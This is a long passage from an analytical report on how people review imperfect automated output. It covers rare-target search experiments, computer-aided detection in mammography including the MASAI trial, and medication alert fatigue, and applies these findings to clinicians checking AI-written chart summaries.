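If people miss rare targets because they do not expect them, raising their expectations should help. Wolfe's group tested this by putting a short block of pictures with many targets, and immediate feedback on each answer, between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, the short block made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that professionals miss rare targets too.

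The feedback came only with the burst, which matters because when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there and so strengthens the habit of answering "no". Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people received feedback after every answer than when they received none. Without feedback, the shift can reverse, and people who sort colored dots or threatening faces begin to include more doubtful cases as the category gets rarer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, considers the two effects together and suggests that feedback may help reconcile them.

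This complicates the idea that clinicians would do better if they got more feedback on their mistakes. A clinician who clicks through to a source note learns immediately whether the summary was right. If the summaries are nearly always right, she gets the kind of feedback that made the laboratory volunteers stricter about reporting a target.

A hospital could instead give reviewers practice on summaries with many errors. The best support for this comes from a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had users sort white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. In every group, 20% of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. The platform mixed in other images to give users feedback, and either 20% or 50% of these were cancerous. Users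 who saw the 50% mix missed fewer cancerous cells among those that needed labels.

Such a remedy can increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They told one group, falsely, that it was missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. That group then missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a hospital, false alarms about AI summaries would mean extra checks of the patient's chart.

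In the same set of experiments, signing a pledge to do their best helped people find a letter among other letters but did not help them find cancers. Explaining the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers, but practicing clinicians presumably already know how important it is.

Adding reviewers helps only if their judgments are combined in the right way. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous. A majority vote among seven students did worse than one student alone, because most of them were biased in the same direction. If one person's alarm is enough to trigger a closer look, two people who each independently miss 51% of cancerous cells would both miss only 26%. Double reading can reduce the prevalence effect in this way, and Kunar and colleagues note that it has. *Comparing Breast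 Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated breast screening, adding planted cancers to the workload was no better than having two people read each case.

### Rare errors in prose

Naito applies the finding about rare targets to AI output, writing that reviewers disproportionately miss rare errors, but he supports this with citations, not a test on text. Tests on text are scarce. Cambridge Assessment's *What impacts success in proofreading*, a literature review by an exam organization, had to borrow from research on readability because few experiments dealt with proofreading.

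Ahr expected proofreaders to catch a larger share of typing errors when the pages contained more of them. He relied partly on a study in which people checked dial settings, which is closer to comparing a summary with its source than searching a picture is. The checkers found 80.6% of the wrong settings when 1.72% of all settings were wrong, and 95.3% when 21.35% were. In 1,000 settings, they would miss about 3 errors at the lower error rate and 10 at the higher, so here too the number of missed errors fell as errors became rarer.

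In a recent test of review with a controlled error rate, Lijo had Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts that contained figures from companies' financial statements. The model could look up one line of a statement at a time, and Lijo told it how often the drafts were wrong. It looked up more lines when the stated error rate was higher. In a separate test with 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups, it caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. Lijo cautions that the results are not direct evidence about people.

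The model's failure without lookups has a parallel in the clinic. A clinician who reads only the summary has almost no sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, to plausible errors, and lowering her criterion would only make her more suspicious of true and false statements alike. The rarity of errors therefore probably matters most by affecting whether she opens the chart.

The shift in criterion should carry over to that decision, since it also appears when people classify cells or match faces, but it may be smaller. Caruso and colleagues compared rare targets with targets present about half the time, and most of the rare conditions had a prevalence of 2% to 5%. A hospital that cuts its error rate from 10% to 5% makes a much smaller change, and the shift was smaller where the gap in prevalence was smaller. Clinicians also lack the single, well-defined target that volunteers in these experiments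 had. An error in a summary may be a wrong dose, a diagnosis from another patient's chart or an omitted operation, and a reviewer who has come to expect one kind may not look for the others.

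## Computer-aided detection in mammography

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that helps radiologists find breast cancer on mammograms, and radiologists have used such software, which is imperfect, ever since. Unlike the volunteers in the search experiments, who looked for rare targets on their own, radiologists had a program that marked places worth a second look. Cancer registries later recorded many of the cancers that both the radiologist and the program had missed.

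### What the marks were for

The older computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyzed a digitized mammogram and placed prompts on areas that might be abnormal. Readers were instructed to study the mammogram in the usual way before looking at the prompts. They then went back to any marked area they had passed over and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The prompts guarded against missed abnormalities. They did not classify the marked areas, and the absence of a prompt did not mean an area was healthy.

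Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied the R2 ImageChecker, a widely used product. Earlier evaluations had found that it marked around 90% of cancers, but it placed about two prompts on each case. Because screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, nearly all the prompts marked healthy tissue.

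Computer-aided detection can mark healthy tissue so often that radiologists recall healthy women or stop taking the marks seriously. It can also fail to mark a cancer, and a radiologist who trusts the tool may take the lack of a mark to mean the mammogram is clear.

### Cancers without a mark

In an earlier British trial, fifty readers read the same 180 cases with and without prompts, and the prompts made no significant difference on average. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to show what readers do when it misses one.

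Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which they chose because the tool had missed them. It had put no prompts on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the cases with the prompts. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 19 other readers saw the same mammograms without prompts.

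| What the tool had done | Cancers | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Readers with prompts missed 79% of the cancers that carried no mark, while readers who had never seen the tool's output missed 54% of the same cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. When those six are excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without.

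The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second experiment only after seeing the first one's results. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with prompts and 6 of the 19 without, a difference that should have favored the readers with prompts.

The experiment shows how readers respond when a tool suddenly gets worse. The tool had missed roughly 30% of cancers in the earlier trial. Here it missed two-thirds, and nobody told the readers. Only ten of them filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful because fewer were distracting. The result shows how much trusting the tool can worsen readers' performance on the cases it gets wrong, but it does not show that a more accurate tool makes readers worse.

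Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. A reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or she may see the abnormality, feel unsure about it, and dismiss it because the tool did not mark it. In the second case, she is using a detection aid as a second opinion on diagnosis. The earlier trial's data fit the second explanation. When readers had been unsure about a healthy woman's mammogram without the tool, seeing it with the tool moved them closer to the correct decision not to recall her. Relying on the absence of a mark therefore spared some healthy women a recall, and it may have been sensible on balance.

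### Readers who gained and readers who lost

An average effect of zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such gains and losses in data from the British trial. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They scored each reader's skill as sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) plus specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) minus 1, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. They then used two statistical models, one for reading without prompts and one for reading with them, to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

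With prompts, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones, a drop from 40% to about 26%. This amounts to about 32 more correct recalls by the less skilled readers and 13 fewer by the most skilled. The tool had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it gave no correct prompt for most of the cancers on which the best readers had the most to contribute.

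This finding is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the boundaries between groups after seeing the results, and the evidence for a loss comes from six readers. They also grouped readers by their scores without the tool, so some of the six may have had a lucky first reading that they would not have repeated. They thought this was unlikely to matter, because a reader's skill score was only weakly related to her sensitivity. When they divided the cancers by whether the tool had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group. The link to missing prompts is therefore inferred from the difficulty of the cancers.

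### Results in everyday screening

Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted the ImageChecker. Their radiologists recalled 80.4% of women with cancer before adoption and 84.0% after it, a difference that could be chance. They also recalled more healthy women, with specificity falling from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. By one estimate, radiologists recalled about 157 more women and sent 15 more for biopsy for each additional cancer they found. That cancer might be a ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that progresses more slowly than invasive cancer.

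Insurance payments helped CAD spread faster than the evidence for it grew. In 2001, American radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, numbered 0.76 per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Leaving out each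 radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the tool does not explain them.

The results look worse for CAD among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup. Radiologists may have used CAD for the harder mammograms, and most of the 107 read nearly all their mammograms with it, which leaves few unaided readings for comparison.

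### False marks and trusted silence

In everyday screening, false marks were the easier harm to see. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 older mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. The CAD tool averaged 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the healthy cases. With its help, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32.2%, and 17 of the 19 improved. All 19 also recalled more healthy women, raising the false recall rate from 16.9% to 23.9%.

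Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, a radiologist would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who does this all year gets into the habit of dismissing marks, much as doctors come to override medication alerts, and will dismiss some correct ones. The readers in Alberdi's study passed over 19% of the cancers that the tool had marked in the right place.

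When a reader trusts the tool because it has marked nothing, the error is harder to see, since the reader does nothing and nobody records it. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 women have cancer, so the chance of cancer before anyone looks at a mammogram is 1 in 200, and a tool marks 45 of those cancers. The table compares a tool that marks the mammograms of 82% of healthy women with one that marks 10%.

| Share of healthy women marked | Cancer among marked women | Cancer among unmarked women |
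|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 360 |
| 10% | 1 in 23 | 1 in 1,800 |

A radiologist learns almost nothing from a mark made by the first tool and slightly more from the absence of one, which is why Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers relied on the absence of marks. An unmarked mammogram is five times as reassuring with the second tool, although both tools miss the same five cancers. Removing false marks therefore gives radiologists a better reason to look less closely where there is no mark.

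Radiologists do not seem to make this calculation. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* describes an experiment in which they estimated the chance of cancer from the system's result and its false alarm rate. They took the false alarm rate into account when the result was positive but ignored it when the result was negative. This suggests that they would find negative results from the two tools in the table equally reassuring, and so would trust the first tool's too much or the second's too little. It also suggests that a better tool would not by itself make them more complacent.

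In laboratory studies, according to *The message matters*, a cue that correctly highlights a cancer reduces misses, but when the cue fails to appear or points elsewhere, people miss more cancers than they would with no tool. Psychologists call this increase in misses the over-reliance effect.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the tool's cues missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the cues from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that the tool cued correctly, 11% against 6%. The experiment did not support some researchers' fear that people would search less carefully if they knew a second look was coming. The results support the unaided first reading called for with older CAD, although a radiologist with a full list could easily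 skip that step.

### Following a wrong category

Current AI systems are neural networks trained on mammograms. They can score a whole examination for risk as well as mark areas, so their output is closer to an opinion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how 27 radiologists respond when that opinion is wrong. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that runs from normal to strongly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that they believed an AI had assigned. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of these categories were wrong.

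When a supposed AI suggested the correct rating, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it suggested a wrong one, they rated about 20% correctly. Moderately experienced radiologists went from 81% to 25%. Experience gave some protection, but even very experienced radiologists went from 82% to 46%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the AI was simulated and that its suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. The two percentages come from different mammograms, so comparing them does not show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 without advice. Because the error rate was fixed at 30%, the experiment cannot show whether people follow wrong advice more readily when the AI is more accurate.

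The result from Dratsch and colleagues need not conflict with that of Povyakalo and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted how often people gave the right answer despite explicit wrong advice, and experts did so more often. Povyakalo and colleagues measured how much readers lost compared with working alone. Their best readers lost most, as a reader who seldom finds the hard cancers alone has little to lose.

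In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms alone and then saw the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own judgment. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust in the AI was the main reason. An AI that agrees with a doctor can therefore make her more confident without giving her any new reason, which matters if she then stops looking. These are the residents' own accounts of why they revised their ratings, so they do not show how often people overrule a correct AI compared with an incorrect one.

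### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on current AI comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

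Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis. False positives did not rise significantly, and the reading workload fell by 44.2%.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported the more important measure of missed cancers, the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from about a third fewer missed cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial met its planned goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI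 and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Radiologists would have caught some at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Earlier diagnosis can still benefit the patient, but the rise in sensitivity overstates how many misses the AI prevented. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, because screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0.

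MASAI is a demanding test of whether radiologists become less careful when AI finds little of concern. Mammograms with low AI scores were read by one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist could see the AI's result. If these radiologists had become much less careful, interval cancers should have risen, but they did not. The total could still hide worse detection on low-scoring mammograms if detection improved on high-scoring ones, just as the British trial's average hid opposite effects.

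*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the absence of an AI flag could not influence them. The AI read each mammogram independently and could send it to the consensus meeting even when no radiologist had picked it. One radiologist and the AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a program where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly.

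### Whether better tools meant more missed cancers

The table gives missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, or per 1,000 women in Sweden.

| Program | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Seven US facilities, older CAD, 1998–2002 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| US digital mammograms, older CAD, 2003–2009 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sweden, current AI, 2021–2022 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because follow-up lasted one year in the United States and about two in Sweden. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the record gives no clear case in which software raised the total number of missed cancers. The best trial, which used the best software, suggests that the total fell.

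Interval cancers include cancers that were not visible at screening as well as misses. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign of cancer at screening and only 17% were clear oversights. Cancers that were not visible add the same number to both groups in a trial, which makes any real difference in misses look smaller than it is.

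These totals do not show whether, as the tools improved, readers missed a larger share of the cancers that the tools missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* partly addresses this with Norwegian screening data. A newer version of the software used in MASAI gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version, but the share for interval cancers did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%).

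In an example with 1,000 cancers, radiologists working alone find 750 and miss 250, and any score below the highest counts as a miss by the tool. The older version of the tool misses 235 cancers, of which the radiologists found 97 and missed 138 (59%). The newer version misses 188, of which they found 49 and missed 139 (74%). The share that the radiologists missed rises by 15 points, although their work is the same in both cases. A hospital that saw such a rise might blame complacency when the cause was a change in which cancers the tool missed.

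Complacency can still do damage on top of this, and a formula shows when. Let s be the share of cancers the tool marks, m₁ the miss rate for marked cancers and m₂ the miss rate for unmarked ones. Then

overall miss rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂

Suppose radiologists miss 20% of cancers without a tool. With one, they miss 10% of the cancers it marks and 50% of those it doesn't. A tool that marks 60% of cancers then raises the overall miss rate to 26%, one that marks 75% leaves it at 20%, and one that marks 90% lowers it to 14%. Even if radiologists missed every cancer the last tool left unmarked, the rate would be 19%, still below the 20% without a tool.

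In the middle range, a more accurate tool can lead to more missed cancers. If an update raises the share of cancers the tool marks from 75% to 80%, and radiologists, trusting it more, miss 70% of unmarked cancers instead of 50%, the overall miss rate rises from 20% to 22%. Older CAD may have operated in or below this range on difficult cancers, since the ImageChecker marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers in the British trial. The formula also assumes that radiologists act on correct marks. If false marks have led them to ignore the tool, m₁ rises as well, and even a tool that marks 90% of cancers may not help.

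### The mammogram and the chart

CAD software added marks to a mammogram that radiologists already had in front of them, so those who distrusted the marks could ignore them and read the image. A chart summary replaces the notes, so clinicians who distrust it have to open the notes and read them. Clinicians also usually read the summary first, which corresponds to the CAD arrangement in which people missed more cancers.

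Radiologists can wrongly trust the absence of a mark, just as clinicians can wrongly trust that a summary is complete. Omissions from a summary are worse because the missing fact is not on the screen, whereas an unmarked area on a mammogram is still visible and a radiologist may notice it anyway. Trivial or outdated facts in a summary are a weaker counterpart to false marks, since they make the summary longer and lead clinicians to skim it.

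The screening process in MASAI was also designed around the AI, which determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. More than one radiologist read the riskiest tenth or so. By contrast, each AI clinical summary usually goes to one clinician, with no indication of which summaries need more careful review.

Mammogram readings can also be checked against later diagnoses. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and registries pick up many of the cancers that radiologists missed. Researchers needed those records, from hundreds of thousands of women, to show that CAD had added no clear benefit after years of routine use. No registry records what a summary leaves out, such as a kidney-transplant assessment, so a poor summarizer could go unnoticed for much longer than CAD's lack of benefit did.

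## Medication alerts that clinicians stop reading

Radiologists who used older CAD software learned to dismiss most of its marks, and doctors who prescribe electronically do the same with drug warnings. Hospital record systems log how doctors respond to every warning, so researchers can count how often they ignore one.

### How a prescribing alert fires

When a clinician orders a drug, the record system uses a database of known hazards to check the order against the patient's other medications, allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts her with a message. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that an alert about two interacting drugs describes the interaction and the harm it could do. The alert often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

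*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the alert system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. When a clinician tried to sign her orders, an alert window opened, and she could not continue until she responded. If one drug set off several alerts, they appeared in the same font and color. She could click "Erase Order", which counted as accepting the alert, or "Override", which placed the order despite the warning. The log does not record whether she read the warning first.

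Many alerts are false alarms because the software has little information about the patient's situation. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode 99 allergy alerts for acetaminophen, a common painkiller. In 89 of these cases, the recorded allergy was to a product that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The software also warned that patients were on two blood thinners when doctors were only switching them from one to the other, because it still counted the old drug as active.

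### How often clinicians override alerts

In 2003 Heleen van der Sijs was leading the introduction of electronic prescribing at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, when physicians told her that they often overrode its alerts without reading them. Her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), includes a literature review that she and colleagues had published in 2006. They found 17 papers on the subject. In the nine that gave figures, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, except for warnings of serious overdose, of which they overrode about a quarter.

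Override rates have not fallen since. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Recent counts from single record systems are higher. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians and pharmacists overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts that same year, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

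### When an override is the right decision

A doctor who orders acetaminophen for a patient who reacted to oxycodone is right to override the alert. Several research teams have therefore asked expert reviewers to judge whether overrides were appropriate.

| Setting | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, interaction alerts, 2009–2011 | 60% | 68% |
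| A 793-bed teaching hospital, over three years | 73% | about 60% |
| Six intensive care units in Boston, 2016–2017 | 89% | 82% |

The intensive care units had the highest override rate and also the largest share of appropriate overrides, so the override rate is a poor measure of safety. However, the samples differ because *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the source of the primary care figures, covered 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, while the intensive care reviewers examined only certain kinds of alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

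A high share of appropriate overrides does not show that clinicians are paying attention. If 82% of alerts are unimportant, a doctor who clicks "Override" every time without reading will be right 82% of the time. A better test is whether clinicians respond differently to different types of alert. In the Boston units they overrode about 97% of the dose and kidney alerts but only 2% of those about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they had not stopped reading altogether. The near-identical override rates for life-threatening and milder allergies in 2023 are a worse sign, although many of the alerts for life-threatening allergies may also have been false alarms.

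Most overrides do no harm. In three studies that van der Sijs and her colleagues reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts, and the two studies that assessed preventability found that few or none of these events were preventable. In the Boston units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones, although the reviewers were certain of the cause in only four of 56 injuries. One patient arrived with an abnormal heart tracing, and a clinician overrode an alert about giving this patient trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, together with an HIV drug. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers considered the override a possible cause.

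### Repeats, not workload

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations of why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort and useless alerts make the sorting harder. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less to any alert as they get used to it.

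The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, which left almost no room for the rate to fall, so the clearest results are for the reminders.

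Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. The researchers did not find that clinicians became desensitized to new reminders over time. Acceptance started with a peak and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients who came later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

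The study compared clinicians without assigning reminders at random, so those with more reminders may have differed in other ways. It also measured workload by annual totals and had no data on interruptions or time pressure, so it does not contradict the flight simulations, in which people missed failures because they had other tasks at that moment.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be showing probability matching, responding to a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile. If so, how often clinicians respond depends on the share of alerts that deserve a response, not on the number they see. Ancker and colleagues also cite research in which physicians who received more alerts did not override a larger share of them.

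### The opposite of complacency, with a similar result

Alert fatigue and complacency are both habits learned from experience. Clinicians come to ignore a system that is usually wrong and to trust one that is usually right. Both habits serve them well in most cases, but they fail in the rare case that looks like all the others, such as the alert about trazodone or a fluent summary that leaves out a blood thinner. The clinician then does not look at the information that would have changed her decision.

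Clinicians who stop reading medication alerts may not see this as a problem, so a hospital may not learn of it through complaints. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant described feeling no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them.

The remedy for ignored alerts is to reduce false alarms, but clinicians who trust a summarizer too much need a reason to look more closely. Software that flags doubtful summaries would give them one, though they would then have to judge both a summarizer that is usually right and a checker that may often be wrong.

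### Why flags lose value as summaries improve

Suppose such a checker flags half of the summaries that contain an error and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. These round numbers are only illustrative.

At an error rate of 10%, 100 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error. The checker flags 50 of these and 45 of the 900 without an error. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real error, is therefore 50 out of 95, or 53%. At an error rate of 1%, only 10 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error. The checker flags 5 of these and about 50 of the other 990, so its positive predictive value falls to 9%.

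| Error rate | Real flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Flags to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 25 | 47.5 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 17% | 5.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 49.5 | 9% | 10.9 |

The checker is equally good in every row. False flags stay at nearly 50 because almost all the summaries are correct, while real flags disappear along with the errors. In general, if p is the error rate, s the share of faulty summaries that the checker flags and f the share of correct ones that it flags,

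positive predictive value = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a checker that flags half of the errors must cut the share of correct summaries it flags from 5% to 0.45% to keep 53% of its flags real. The ratio of real to false flags equals p / (1 − p) multiplied by s / f, where p is the error rate, s is the share of errors flagged and f is the share of correct summaries flagged. Because p / (1 − p) falls from 1/9 to 1/99, s / f must rise elevenfold, from 10 to 110.

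Catching more errors does not solve the problem. Suppose 1% of summaries contain errors, and a checker flags all of them but also flags 5% of correct summaries. Only 17% of its flags would be correct. To get back to 53%, it could flag no more than 0.9% of correct summaries. If the better summarizer leaves mainly subtle errors, the checker will probably also catch fewer of them. If it caught a quarter instead of half, and still flagged 5% of correct summaries, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

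A checker that judges individual statements faces a lower error rate than one that judges whole summaries. Suppose each summary has 20 statements, and one summary in ten contains a single wrong one. Then 1,000 summaries contain 20,000 statements, of which 100 are wrong. If the checker flags half of the wrong statements and 5% of the others, it raises 50 real flags and 995 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags are real. A vendor that quotes a false flag rate should therefore say whether it applies to statements or to whole summaries.

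More accurate summaries can still leave fewer errors uncaught, even if clinicians check fewer flags. Suppose clinicians behave as probability matching predicts, checking 53% of flags when 53% are real and 9% when 9% are real, and catch errors only by checking flags. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 summaries contain 100 errors, of which clinicians catch about 26 and miss 74. At 1%, the same number of summaries contain 10 errors, of which clinicians catch on average less than one and miss nine or ten. Their miss rate rises from 74% to 95%, but the number of missed errors falls to about an eighth. The hospital loses most of the benefit of the checker, which now prevents about one error per 2,000 summaries.

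### What reduced alert fatigue, and what it cost

The simplest fix is to remove alerts of little value. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview switched off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. Over the next five months, 16.0% of medication orders set off an alert, down from 25.6% in the five months before. Clinicians erased 7.4% of the orders that set off alerts, up from 5.3%.

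The higher acceptance rate after the hospital switched off intermediate interaction alerts may not reflect better attention. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, while the number accepted fell from 398 to 175. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, switching off the intermediate alerts would have produced the same figures without any change in behavior. The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to other alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it is unclear whether the 223 lost acceptances would have protected anyone.

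A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides stronger evidence. The units switched in random order to software that showed interaction alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, this resulted in patients receiving 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result partly reflects the introduction of alerts in the other four.

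Hospitals can also make important alerts harder to dismiss. At two academic medical centers in Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to an alert that nearly blocked orders for warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can increase its effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases with the stronger alert and 13.5% with standard practice. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. A false alarm that would take seconds to dismiss may delay a patient's treatment if the clinician cannot dismiss it.

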